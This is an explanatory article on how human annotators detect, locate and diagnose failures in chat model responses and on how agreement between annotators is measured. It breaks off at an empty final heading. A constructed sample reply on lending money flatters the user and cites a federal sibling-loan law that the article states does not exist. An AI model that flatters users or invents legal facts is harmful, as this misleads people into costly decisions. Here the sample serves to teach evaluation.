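# How Human Annotators Detect and Diagnose Failures in Language Model Chat Responses

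## What are annotators asked to do when they judge a chat response?

Chat models are programs such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini that write a reply to whatever a person types. The companies that build them pay people called annotators to read and judge those replies, though job adverts may call the role "AI trainer", "AI writing evaluator" or "fact checker". An annotator has to decide later whether the response to someone else's question was any good, usually knowing nothing about that user beyond the words on the screen.

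Some annotators are full-time staff at the big model companies (Cai and Li, *Users as Annotators*, 2025). Many others are contractors for data companies, which sell the finished labels. Scale AI, for instance, owns the gig platform Outlier, and its customers include OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. Eliza Partika, a freelance journalist, describes the job in Nieman Lab's *Meet the journalists training AI models for Meta and OpenAI* (2025). She works in half-hour blocks on real, anonymised conversations and rates the responses against a rubric (a written list of criteria). If the user wanted a cover letter, she checks that it uses the experience the job description calls for and has the right tone. If the user asked about Hamlet's soliloquy, she checks the reading against current thinking on the play. She looks things up when the response is about science or maths.

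The business has grown so large that one start-up, Mercor, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists who takes these jobs: laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, people with a second job in the evenings, and recent graduates with advanced degrees. Partika mostly earned $17 to $20 an hour. For roles in law, medicine and finance, advertised rates in December 2026 ran from $24 on one platform to $300 on another, according to AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, a job board's own tally. The work is also unstable. In an account published by Longreads (2026), a screenwriter describes being hired and dropped by four platforms on seven projects between February and April of that year. Such turnover leaves little time to learn any one set of instructions.

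### What the labels are for

The simplest use of raters' scores is to measure how well a system works. In Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, a Google spokesperson said that the scores do not directly change the company's algorithms but, when combined, help it measure how well its systems work. A developer can also use combined scores to compare two models, or two versions of one model.

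Developers also use annotators' labels to train chat models. Annotators pick one response from each pair, and developers use these choices to train a reward model, which learns to give higher scores to responses like the ones people picked. The developers then adjust the chat model so that it produces high-scoring responses more often. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, in a passage that ConductAtlas reproduces, lists "preference selection" among the jobs the company gives to workers from data platforms, along with safety evaluation and adversarial testing (trying to provoke bad behaviour).

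A third use is repair. For *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a dataset from the chip company Nvidia, one group of annotators wrote comments on responses and a separate group rewrote the responses to match. The researchers trained one model to write such comments and another to make such edits, then ran both on a chat model's drafts. The combination scored 92.7 on Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, compared with 90.4 for OpenAI's o1-preview. Feedback on what is wrong seems to help a model fix it, though not by a huge margin. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), the open model GPT-OSS fixed the problem in 54.7% of its revisions on hard prompts when it had feedback, and in 48.5% when it had none.

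### Finding a failure, placing it, naming it

A failure is any way in which a response falls short of what the request, the facts or a stated standard requires. One response can contain several failures. Detection means deciding whether a response contains any. Localisation means marking where a failure is, and diagnosis means saying what kind of failure it is and, where possible, what caused it. Severity is a separate judgement of how much the failure matters.

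Translation annotators have for years recorded the location, type and severity of each error separately. *Bridging the Gap*, a survey of feedback formats by Fernandes, Madaan and colleagues, gives the example of a Portuguese sentence about the best food in the world, mistranslated into English as "The worst food in the world are Portuguese". An annotator marks "worst" as a major accuracy error and "are" as a minor fluency error.

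*LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) defines span annotation in general terms as highlighting stretches of text and labelling each one. The result is a set of tuples ⟨*s*, *e*, *c*, *r*⟩, where *s* and *e* are the positions where a stretch starts and ends, with *s* smaller than *e*, *c* is a category from a fixed list, and *r* is an optional reason. The positions locate the failure, and the category and reason can give a diagnosis. An empty set means that the annotator detected nothing. Whether the category is diagnostic depends on who wrote the list. In the translation data that Kasner and colleagues used, the only categories are "major" and "minor", so the labels give severity but no diagnosis.

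### One bad answer, annotated six ways

Suppose a user writes that her brother wants to borrow $5,000, that he never repaid an earlier loan, and that she needs the money for her own rent. Should she lend it to him? The model responds:

> It says a lot about you that you would even consider this. Your generosity is what holds a family together. And you are safer than you were last time: under federal law, siblings have to repay loans to each other within twelve months. I would lend him the $5,000 and ask him to sign a short note with the amount and the date.

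The opening flatters the user instead of advising her. The law does not exist. The rent never comes up.

For the preference judgement, the annotator chooses the better of two responses, so they also need a second response, B: "I would say no. You need this money for rent, and he still owes you from last time. If you want to help, offer an amount you could afford never to see again." The checklist below uses the ten yes/no questions that Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked crowdworkers in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. The crowdworkers were annotators recruited through an online platform, with no training required in any subject.

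| Format | What a careful annotator might submit |
|---|---|
| Score, 1 to 5 | 2 |
| Preference | B is better |
| Yes/no checklist | Factually incorrect: yes. Harmful: yes. Outside a chatbot's scope: yes. Fluency, repetition, refusal, formatting, relevance, inconsistency with the request, self-contradiction: no |
| Highlighted spans | "It says a lot … family together": flattery, minor. "under federal law … twelve months": invented fact, major. "I would lend him the $5,000": ignores the user's situation, major |
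| Free-text comment | "The response is slightly helpful. Asking for a signed note is sensible. But no federal law makes siblings repay each other within a year, and a user who believes this may lend money she never gets back. She said she needs the $5,000 for rent, and the response does not mention it. The praise at the start adds nothing." |
| Edit | "You need this $5,000 for rent, and your brother has not repaid the last loan, so I would not lend it. If you want to help him later, lend only what you can afford to lose, and ask him to sign a short note with the amount and the date." |

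The score shows how poorly the annotator thought of the response, but not why. The annotator may have noticed all, some or none of the flattery, the fake law and the missing rent, and a 2 is consistent with all eight combinations. Someone who noticed none of them might have found the tone grating. The preference also leaves out the reason, and it holds even less information, a single bit.

Three annotators might all give the response a 2 and choose B for different reasons. One cannot stand flattery, another is a lawyer who spots the invented rule, and the third remembers the rent. The developer sees perfect agreement but cannot tell from the labels whether to train the model to flatter less, have it look up legal claims, or improve its use of details in the request. A reward model trained on these labels has the same problem. B is shorter than the first response and mentions no law, so "prefer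 short answers" explains the choice about as well as "take the rent into account" does. Thousands of other pairs will resolve some of this ambiguity, but only where the defects occur separately often enough.

A developer learns more when the score is split into several, such as one for correctness and one for tone. But Wang and colleagues point out that a low correctness score does not show where the mistake is in a response, which can be thousands of words long.

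Giving scores and preferences takes more effort than it appears to. Fernandes and colleagues report that people find it hard to reduce a complex output to one number, and that ranking tends to be easier. Ranking can still be difficult because one response is seldom better in every way. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) timed their annotators and found that just choosing between two long responses took 419 seconds on average. Nearly all of that time must go to reading and weighing the responses. Still, preferences may be enough if a developer only wants to know which of two models people like better.

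A checklist adds a partial diagnosis. From the "yes" under factuality, the developer learns that the annotator found a false statement, but not which one. A checklist misses whatever its designer did not foresee. None of the ten questions covers flattery or leaving out something important. The question about inconsistency covers only responses that misstate the request, and this response drops part of it instead. An annotator can record the missing rent only under "harmful", and only by reading that word broadly. The scope question treats it as an error when a chatbot gives opinions as if it were a person, so "I would lend him" gets a "yes", as would Response B, even though the user asked for an opinion. Some questions also take more effort to answer than others. Anyone can see a refusal, but Hosking and colleagues note that checking facts takes significantly more effort, and in this case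 it means searching for a law that doesn't exist.

Highlighted spans preserve the most structure because they record each fault's place, kind and, if the form asks for it, severity. They handle omissions badly, since there is no text to highlight for something like the missing rent. The annotator in the table marked the recommendation, which the rent should have changed, but another might reasonably mark the whole response, or nothing. Unmarked text is also ambiguous. CH-Wang and colleagues did not ask annotators to mark every fault, so an unmarked sentence may be sound, or the annotator may have stopped marking faults.

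Marking spans adds less time than one might expect. When the same study's annotators also highlighted what they liked and disliked and ticked boxes for their reasons, the time per pair rose 9%, from 419 to 455 seconds. They marked an average of 4.7 disliked spans per response. Reading took most of the time because the responses were long answers to deliberately hard questions about a source document, so marking would add a larger share on a four-sentence reply about a loan. The extra detail seems to have been useful for training. The researchers had a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, rewrite the disliked spans, then trained it on the before-and-after versions. On an Elo scale (the rating system from chess), it reached 1634 with human judges, compared with 1465 for the same model trained on plain preferences. This result is based on 263 comparisons by four people, and the 95% interval for the gap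 runs from 4 to 247 points, so it is much clearer that the model did better than by how much.

Annotators can write anything in a free-text comment, including the omission and why it matters. But because the comments aren't uniform, someone has to read them or sort them into categories before anyone can count how often the model invents laws. How much annotators write depends heavily on the instructions. Wang and colleagues required 2 to 10 sentences and got 438 characters on average. In *Help Me Write a Story* (2025), 64 annotators judged feedback on stories and could write "n/a" if they saw no problem with the writing. The median item took 82.3 seconds, and the average comment was 56.5 characters, about the length of "made-up law, and ignores that the $5,000 is the rent".

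An edit is the only format that shows what the annotator wanted instead, but it doesn't show why. In the table, the editor removed the law, and the new text doesn't reveal whether they knew it was false or thought it was dull. When an edit replaces nearly every sentence, as this one does, comparing the two versions no longer shows where the faults were. Responses that most annotators had rated "not helpful" needed rewriting from scratch, so Wang and colleagues left them out. They also had each editor write a summary of the changes, which provides some of the missing diagnosis.

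Editing is the most laborious format. CH-Wang and colleagues describe it as mentally demanding and hard to scale, and people under that kind of load take shortcuts. In the early rounds of HelpSteer3, many editors ignored the comments and changed what they personally disliked. Their edits shortened the responses by 122 characters on average, probably because deleting is easier than writing, the researchers suggest. Edits therefore need checking too, and the guidelines in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* ask annotators to look for the "superficial fix", a revision that mentions a change without making it. A new loan answer that began "Taking your rent into account" but still recommended lending the $5,000 would be a superficial fix.

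### Short of what?

Each defect in the loan answer has to be judged against a different standard. The request states the rent, so anyone can check that part of the response against it. The law is a question of fact that annotators have to check outside the conversation. The flattery conflicts with neither the request nor the facts. It is a failure if the developer has a written policy against sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Without a policy, the judgment depends on the reader's taste, and many readers like praise.

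The ten questions from Hosking and colleagues mix these standards. Annotators judge formatting against what the prompt required, factuality against the world regardless of the request, and scope against a policy on how a chatbot should behave. A separate group of annotators in the same study gave scores from 1 to 5 using whatever criteria they felt were important. An annotator may also be able to apply only some of the standards. Google asks its raters to rate the parts of a prompt they understand, so someone with no medical training can report bad formatting in an answer about heart disease, but the lack of a medical complaint from them is little evidence that the medicine is right.

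The main standard depends on the domain. Annotators judge maths responses mainly against the facts. For code, Wang and colleagues told annotators to consider whether the program had enough explanatory comments and followed a published guide to good practice, which is a written policy. For responses in other languages, they told annotators to watch for replies in a language the user did not expect, which is a matter of the request. Judging fiction is mostly a matter of taste, although a response can also fail the request, for example by giving a limerick to a user who asked for a sonnet. Partika's Hamlet question falls between fact and taste, because the standard is what informed readers currently think.

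Personal advice draws on all of these, and on information that is not in the conversation. The user with the brother, for example, knows whether the rent is due on Friday or in three months. Cai and Li say that users are the best judges of answers to their own questions, and ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two responses and asks which is better. But users have little reason to answer carefully, and some click at random. A paid annotator reads more closely but must guess any facts the conversation leaves out. If one annotator guesses that the rent is due on Friday and another guesses that it is due in three months, they will disagree about how bad the advice is even though both read the conversation correctly.

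## How is agreement between annotators measured, and what does disagreement mean?

Suppose two annotators read the same 100 chat responses and flag any that contain an invented fact. Both flag the same 2 responses. Each also flags 4 that the other doesn't, and neither flags the remaining 90.

| | B flags | B passes |
|---|---|---|
| A flags | 2 | 4 |
| A passes | 4 | 90 |

Raw agreement is the share of responses that get the same label from both annotators, in this case 92%. The figure is high mainly because neither annotator flagged 90 of the 100 responses, and agreement on those is easy to reach. Of the ten responses that at least one annotator flagged, they agreed on only two. A third annotator who passed every response without reading it would agree with A on 94%.

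### Correcting for chance

Researchers therefore subtract the agreement they would expect from chance. One of the earliest and most common ways to do this is Cohen's kappa, as James explains in *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to agreement statistics. If *a* is the raw agreement and *e* is the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (*a* − *e*) / (1 − *e*)

The value *e* is how often the annotators would agree if they flagged responses at their usual rates without looking at them. A and B each flag 6%, so both would flag a given response 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.36% of the time and both would pass it 0.94 × 0.94 = 88.36% of the time. Adding these gives *e* = 0.8872, so kappa is (0.92 − 0.8872) / (1 − 0.8872), or about 0.29. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level.

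Raw agreement can also be 92% when the failure is common, for example if both annotators flag the same 46 of 100 responses, each flags 4 that the other does not, and neither flags the remaining 46. Each annotator then flags half of the responses, so *e* falls to 0.5 and kappa rises to 0.84.

The annotators disagree on 8 responses in both cases. When failures are rare, two people flagging at random would disagree on only about 11 responses in 100, so 8 is a small improvement on chance. When half the responses fail, they would disagree on 50, so 8 is a large improvement.

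Kappa is also unstable when failures are rare. If B had flagged one more of the responses that A flagged, kappa would have risen from 0.29 to 0.42.

The same thing happens with real data. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, labelled 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. In four of the studies, fewer than 14% of the labels were positive. Raw agreement exceeded 85% in all four, but Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa, was below 0.45.

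This makes Landis and Koch's popular verbal scale for kappa risky. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* lists its bands as "slight" (up to 0.20), "fair", "moderate", "substantial" and "almost perfect" (above 0.80). Agreement on the two sets of labels above would count as "fair" for one and "almost perfect" for the other, although the annotators disagreed equally often in both. Landis and Koch acknowledged that the bands were arbitrary.

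### Why AC1 is not simply the right one

Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa but a different correction. If π is the average share of responses that the two annotators flag, then

AC1 = (*a* − γ) / (1 − γ), where γ = 2π(1 − π)

For the rare failure, γ is 0.1128 and AC1 is 0.91. For the common failure, γ is 0.5 and AC1 equals kappa, at 0.84.

Kappa's correction treats every label as a possible guess. Gwet instead assumed that annotators are sure about some responses and guess at random on the others. Nobody can observe which labels are guesses, so Gwet estimated how common guessing is from the balance of the labels. The estimate is highest when the labels split evenly and close to zero when nearly every response passes.

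Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, suggest that AC1 might always be appropriate. Their three evaluators classified 57 clinical trials, and one question was whether each trial randomised individuals or whole communities. On that question, raw agreement was 0.84, kappa was 0.04 and AC1 was 0.88. Zec and colleagues treat the low kappa as a distortion.

Their counts suggest otherwise. One evaluator never answered "community", another did four times, and another six times. The 0.84 matches 48 unanimous trials out of 57, which leaves nine trials for those ten "community" labels. So only one trial can have received the label from two evaluators. AC1 was still 0.88, even though the evaluators hardly agreed on which trials deserved the rare "community" label.

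Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, explain why this happens. If two annotators flag at the same rate, γ is the rate at which they would *disagree* by chance, and that rate shrinks as failures become rarer. In the rare-failure example, AC1 would be about 0.87 if A and B had each placed their six flags at random, and 0.86 if they had flagged no response in common. Vach and Gerke conclude that nobody should apply the Landis and Koch bands to AC1.

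A developer probably wants to know how often one annotator flags what the other flagged, which neither kappa nor AC1 directly measures. Here, that happens one time in three. Publishing the four counts lets readers calculate this rate, kappa and AC1.

A negative kappa means the annotators agreed less often than chance would predict. They may be applying opposite rules, for instance if one flags every refusal as a failure and the other flags every risky answer. A value just below zero may be bad luck in a small sample. But when failures are rare, it can also mean that the annotators disagree about every response either of them flagged. If A and B each flag 6% of responses and never flag the same one, kappa is −0.06, the lowest value possible at those rates.

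Alpha can also be negative because of how the responses were selected. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) report an alpha of −0.69 for one group of chat responses, which they picked because the annotators' judgements of it were far apart.

### Scores, sets of labels and highlighted passages

Basic kappa handles two annotators and one label per response. Krippendorff's alpha handles any number of annotators, several kinds of scale and missing labels. Its formula is 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ, where *D*ₒ is the observed disagreement and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. For A and B's rare flags, alpha and kappa are both 0.29.

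Calculating alpha requires a rule for how far apart two labels are. On a scale from 1 to 5, a common choice is the squared difference, which counts a 1 against a 5 as a much larger disagreement than a 4 against a 5. Sets of labels need a different rule, one that counts partial agreement. For example, one annotator may mark the loan answer from the previous section as "flattery" and "invented fact", and another only as "invented fact".

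*Measuring Agreement on Set-valued Items (MASI) for Semantic and Pragmatic Annotation* (Passonneau, 2006) presents the MASI distance, which gives partial credit when two annotators' label sets overlap. The calculation divides the number of shared labels by the number of distinct labels used, then multiplies by 1 if the sets are identical, 2/3 if one contains the other, 1/3 if they only overlap and 0 if they share nothing. The distance is 1 minus the result. For the loan answer, it is 1 − (1/2 × 2/3), or 2/3.

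For numerical scores, researchers can use the intraclass correlation (ICC). Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, describe it as the variance of interest, here how much the responses really differ in quality, divided by the total variance. The rest of the variance comes from the annotators. If the responses have a variance of 1.5 and the annotators add 0.5, the ICC is 0.75. If the same annotators score responses that are closer in quality, with a variance of 0.25, the ICC drops to 0.33 even though they are working just as carefully. So ICC has much the same problem as kappa when the responses are too alike.

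The ICC also has different versions, including "consistency" and "absolute agreement". Suppose one annotator scores three responses 2, 3 and 4, and a more lenient colleague scores them 3, 4 and 5. The consistency ICC is a perfect 1 because both annotators rank and space the responses identically. The absolute agreement ICC is 0.67 because it also counts the one-point difference. Liljequist and colleagues recommend reporting both when annotators differ in severity. A developer comparing two models can accept a harsh annotator who scores both, but an annotator who scores only the first could unfairly lower that model's scores relative to the other's.

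For highlighted passages, researchers often use F1, which is twice the number of matching spans divided by the total number of spans the two annotators marked. Unmarked text doesn't enter the formula, so a long stretch of faultless prose doesn't inflate the score. The score does depend on what counts as a match. If one annotator's highlight of the invented law starts at "under federal law" and another's starts at "siblings", an exact-match F1 is 0 even though they found the same failure. James describes a less strict measure, gamma, which lines up the spans before scoring differences in position and category.

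Annotators who mark the same passage may still label it differently. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of book reviews in which two annotators marked passages that expressed an evaluation. Agreement (F1) was 0.70 for finding the passages, but only 0.52 to 0.59 for the three categories of attitude.

### Annotators can agree and both be wrong

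All of these statistics compare annotators with each other. If ten of the 90 responses that neither A nor B flagged contained invented facts, raw agreement, kappa and AC1 would not change.

Annotators are likely to make the same mistakes when they have similar backgrounds or follow the same faulty instructions. In the clinical trial study, the evaluators labelled most trials as having a "parallel" design, in which each group of patients gets one treatment throughout. Zec and colleagues say the evaluators lacked the expertise to distinguish the less common designs. This gap in knowledge still produced fairly high agreement, with an AC1 of 0.78 for that question.

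The overlap between annotators gives a rough idea of how many failures they both missed. B flagged two of the six responses that A flagged, or a third. If every flag is correct and the two miss failures independently, B also found about a third of all the failures. B flagged six responses, so the total would be about 18, including 8 that neither annotator caught. If both overlook the same kinds of failure, the true number is higher, so the figure is more useful as a warning that failures were missed than as an estimate of how many.

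Checking annotators' accuracy directly requires an answer that does not come from them. Researchers can plant an error in a sound response, such as a wrong date or dose, mix the response into the annotators' ordinary work and count how many flag it. They can measure false alarms by including sound responses in the same batch. Planted errors may be easier to find than real ones, though. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) note this problem in *VariErr NLI* for wrong labels that researchers insert into datasets. It is probably safer to use real model errors that someone has confirmed.

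Developers can check maths against verified answers and code against tests. A lawyer could settle whether the law cited in the loan answer exists, but not whether the opening compliment was too much.

Sometimes the gold standard is only another annotator's labels. Imamovic and colleagues compared student linguists with a senior researcher, whose labels for 440 sentences they treated as correct. A match with the senior researcher is better evidence that a label is correct than a match between two students, but it still shows only that two annotators agree.

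### What divides people about chat responses

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of why annotators disagree about chat responses. It uses two datasets in which several annotators judged each pair of responses. In MultiPref, four people compared each pair. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored each response from 1 to 5, and the researchers inferred preferences from the differences between scores.

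Zhang and colleagues counted a pair of responses as diverging if annotators disagreed about which was better. They excluded pairs for which every annotator reported a tie or only a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. Weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

They drew up a list of causes from 100 diverging pairs in each dataset. The table gives the share of diverging pairs with each cause.

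| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified request | Asked to pretend to be a database server, one response describes itself and the other plays the part | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 356 words or 53 on whether to give a gold or silver necklace | 38% | 44% |
| Format | A numbered list or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Two bean recipes in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
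| Complexity | A more or less technical account of Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal over safety | Whether to say how to discipline a pet physically | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal over ability | Whether to attempt a garbled sum | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | Ideas for a game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Two kinds of refusal | Two ways of challenging a loaded question about Latinos | 20% | 0% |
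| Errors | A wrong algorithm in a number theory answer | 14% | 24% |

The columns add up to more than 160% because a pair can have several causes. Annotators disagree over errors in a response either because some miss them or because they differ about how much the errors matter. In the loan example, one annotator may not know that the law is invented, while another knows but thinks the advice about a signed note makes up for it.

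To test the list, three of the researchers who wrote it separately labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset, and they agreed moderately well. Kappa was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2 when only an identical set of causes counted as a match. Alpha with the MASI distance, which gives credit for partly matching sets, was 0.68 and 0.62.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences and not from annotators' mistakes. More than 75% involved things like length, complexity or an underspecified request. Their conclusion seems too strong. The percentages are good evidence of what could divide annotators but weaker evidence of what did, because the researchers inferred the causes from the responses afterwards. A difference in length is easy to see whether or not it changed anyone's mind, while an invented law is much harder to notice. There is also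 no category for an annotator who misread the question or clicked the wrong button, so such mistakes will usually be counted under some visible difference between the responses.

### Noise to average away, or information to keep?

If disagreement is noise, the remedy is to add annotators. Suppose each annotator judges a response correctly 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent. A majority of three will be right about 90% of the time, and a majority of five about 94%.

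Averaging works badly if annotators really do prefer different things. If 60% of users like long answers and 40% like short ones, a thousand extra votes will only make the developer more certain that long answers win, and the average will still hide the 40%'s preference. Zhang and colleagues found that reward models were about as decisive on pairs of responses that divided people as on pairs where people agreed. Similarly, on the MultiPref dataset, an LLM judge (a language model that evaluates responses) picked a winner in 73.8% of the pairs that divided people and 73.1% of the pairs with a clear favourite.

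*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) proposes that some annotators may also have no settled view to record. Survey researchers have found for decades that people asked the same political question months apart often give nearly unrelated answers. Similarly, an annotator who has never thought about how an AI should discuss a sensitive topic still has to give an answer. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent annotators from existing data, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Random errors in both directions would tend to cancel out, but these did not, so adding more annotators of the same kind would not fix the problem.

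The most useful test is to give people the same responses again some weeks later. Someone who really prefers short answers should mostly choose the short one both times, unlike someone who is guessing. Swapping the order of the responses or rewording the question shows whether the choice depended on the presentation.

Dsouza and Kovatchev had 33 graduate students judge chat responses in two formats at different times, once by scoring each response and once by choosing between two. The students' choices agreed with their own earlier scores with a kappa of 0.50. Different students agreed with each other with a kappa of about 0.40 in either format. If stable personal taste explained most of the disagreement, students should have agreed with themselves much more than with each other. The change of format will have lowered the 0.50 somewhat, but the small gap still suggests that much of the disagreement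 did not come from stable taste.

Another test is to ask annotators for reasons and then let them reconsider. Weber-Genzel and colleagues did this for the simpler task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Four annotators explained every label, and at least a month later they judged all the explanations, including their own, with names removed. They rejected or were no longer sure of 11% of their own explanations. Alpha rose from 0.35 to 0.50 when the researchers dropped the labels behind those explanations, and to 0.69 when they kept only labels that most of the other annotators accepted. The rise to 0.69 is partly automatic, since removing unpopular labels is bound to increase agreement. But even the labels that annotators still supported when they reviewed their own explanations averaged 1.5 different answers per item, which suggests that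 only some of the original disagreement was error.

It also helps to look at where annotators disagree, because careless slips should be scattered across the data, while ambiguous items should divide many different annotators. Nakamura and colleagues tested this by having the three researchers, all PhD students, 13 language models and 165 crowdworkers apply identical codebooks to those 14 sets of political texts. The researchers did not discuss difficult cases, and their alpha ranged from 0.87 for spotting negative campaigning to −0.02 for emotive rhetoric.

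Apart from one old, weak model, the language models agreed with the researchers about as well as the researchers agreed with each other. The models also tended to disagree on the same texts as the researchers. In the seven studies with higher human agreement, the chance that two randomly chosen models would disagree was about 8% when the researchers were unanimous and 25% when they were split. Crowdworkers also disagreed more on the texts that split the researchers, though they matched the researchers less well overall than the models did.

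Nakamura and colleagues take this as a sign of ambiguity in the texts or the codebook. Independent slips are unlikely to explain most of the disagreement, but a text can also be hard without being ambiguous. If a passage has one correct reading that takes specialist knowledge to see, both people and models may disagree about it, and the remedy is then to consult an expert rather than rewrite the codebook.

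Their stronger evidence comes from changing the instructions. For one task, they wrote clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, then had everyone label the same texts again. Alpha among the three researchers rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, though it must have helped that they had written the new rules and had seen the texts before. The models had no such advantage, and most of the recent ones also agreed more with the researchers, while two of the weaker models agreed less.

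Dsouza and Kovatchev's results seem different because few of their responses caused strong disagreement in both formats. The overlap was 0.25, where 1 would mean exactly the same responses. The true overlap is probably higher, because with only two annotators per response, one odd judgement could change whether a response counted as causing strong disagreement. Their instructions also deliberately left "quality" undefined, so changing the format may have changed what the students thought they were judging, whereas Nakamura and colleagues kept the question the same.

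Consistent answers don't prove that annotators who disagree have different values. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. Each could give the same answer every time, but they would be answering different questions. Researchers can check for this by asking annotators what they meant, or by replacing "helpful" with separate questions about information and support.

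A developer could do something similar with the loan request by adding a line saying that the rent is due on Friday and having the same annotators judge the same advice again. If they now agree, they had been guessing differently about the user's situation. If they still disagree, the missing date was not the main cause of their disagreement.

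## Which failures do annotators notice, and which do they miss?

Annotators easily notice failures they can see just by reading the response, such as a refusal to answer. They miss many false statements, especially confident ones, and probably many omissions. The most detailed evidence comes from Hosking and colleagues, whose ten yes/no questions were the source of the checklist for the loan answer.

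Their first experiment used 900 responses to three kinds of request: summarise a news article, write a product description from an Amazon specification, or explain how to do something, such as make sloe gin. Four language models wrote most of the responses, and people wrote the rest. One group of crowdworkers answered the ten questions about each response. A different group, who never saw the questions, scored the same responses from 1 to 5.

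The checklist group agreed least about factual errors (AC1 of 0.64) and most about refusals (0.94). Hosking and colleagues attribute the lower agreement on factual errors to the effort of checking facts. Their explanation is plausible, but these scores are weak evidence for it, because AC1 tends to be high when a label is rare, and the group marked only about 2% of responses as refusals.

### What moves the overall score

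To find out which errors mattered to the people giving overall scores, Hosking and colleagues fitted a regression of the form

score = *b* − (*w*₁*e*₁ + *w*₂*e*₂ + … + *w*₁₀*e*₁₀)

Each *e* is 1 if the checklist group reported that type of error and 0 otherwise. Each *w* is the number of points that the error takes off the score. Lasso, the method used to fit the weights, penalises large weights and so sets a weight to zero when knowing about that type of error does little to improve the prediction.

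Refusals lowered scores the most, while factual errors and inconsistencies with the request lowered them far less. Four types of error had no weight, but they were the rarest, each appearing in around 1% of responses or less, so this doesn't mean that people would tolerate a harmful answer. Rarity can't explain the low weight for factual errors, because the checklist group reported them in 6% of responses, three times as often as refusals.

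The scorers may have missed the factual errors, or noticed them but not cared much. The weight would also be lower if the checklist group marked errors that weren't there, since the scorers wouldn't have taken points off for them.

A more recent experiment suggests that people both miss factual errors and forgive them. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people answers to 18 general questions on subjects such as health and law. Some answers were true and some deliberately false, and most participants also saw a few refusals. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the true answers only about 0.8 points more accurate than the false ones, so they can't have recognised the falsehoods reliably. They did recognise them to some extent, but still preferred false answers to refusals. Satisfaction was roughly 3 for false answers and 1.2 for refusals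 with no explanation. Giving a reason raised satisfaction with refusals to 1.9 when they were infrequent. The participants had no personal stake in the answers, which may have made wrong ones easier to forgive.

People judging answers to their own questions also dislike refusals. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed nearly 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare responses from two anonymous models. As Kireyev (2026) reports in *RAW*, refusals on ethical grounds won 8% of these comparisons, against 36% for ordinary responses. These figures don't adjust for differences between the requests, and models refuse some kinds of request much more than others.

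Kireyev looked at near-identical prompts that the same model sometimes refused and sometimes answered. For about half of the models with enough data, a refusal reduced the chance that the user sent another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other half showed no clear effect. This doesn't mean that refusals are failures, since users may dislike a refusal that the developer's policy requires.

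### A good answer under the wrong question

Hosking and colleagues also tested whether annotators could judge one quality of a response separately from the others. They showed some responses under the wrong request, so a correct recipe for sloe gin might appear under a question about mending a bicycle tyre. The crowdworkers scored the mismatched response below the other response in its pair more than 97% of the time, so they were paying attention.

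When responses were mismatched with a new request, the annotators correctly marked them down for relevance and for inconsistency with the request, and their judgements of repetition, formatting and refusal hardly changed. However, they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions, even though changing the request doesn't affect whether a response's statements are true or contradict each other.

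Hosking and colleagues suspect a halo effect, in which an overall impression of a response affects how annotators judge its separate qualities. An annotator who has decided that a response is bad will expect to find errors in it.

The factual errors may have another explanation. If a description of a kettle appears under the specification for a lamp, "holds 1.5 litres" is false as a statement about the lamp. Annotators were supposed to judge facts regardless of the request, but some may not have. This explanation fits self-contradiction less well, because self-contradiction depends only on the response, so a halo effect seems likely to account for at least some of the change.

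The halo effect appeared in two judgements that take some thought, but not in the judgement of whether the response was a refusal, which takes almost none. Perhaps annotators rely on their overall impression mainly when they haven't checked for the specific failure. If so, when several error rates improve together, some of the improvement may not be real. For example, a model that learns to stay on topic may appear to make fewer factual errors even if it makes just as many.

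Overall scores may have a similar problem. The checklist group also scored each response, and their scores correlated more strongly with nearly every type of error than the other group's did. Hosking and colleagues attribute this to priming, in which seeing a list of errors makes people give those errors more weight. But the same people scored the responses and labelled the errors, so a bad impression of a response could have both lowered its score and led them to mark errors in it.

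### Confident mistakes

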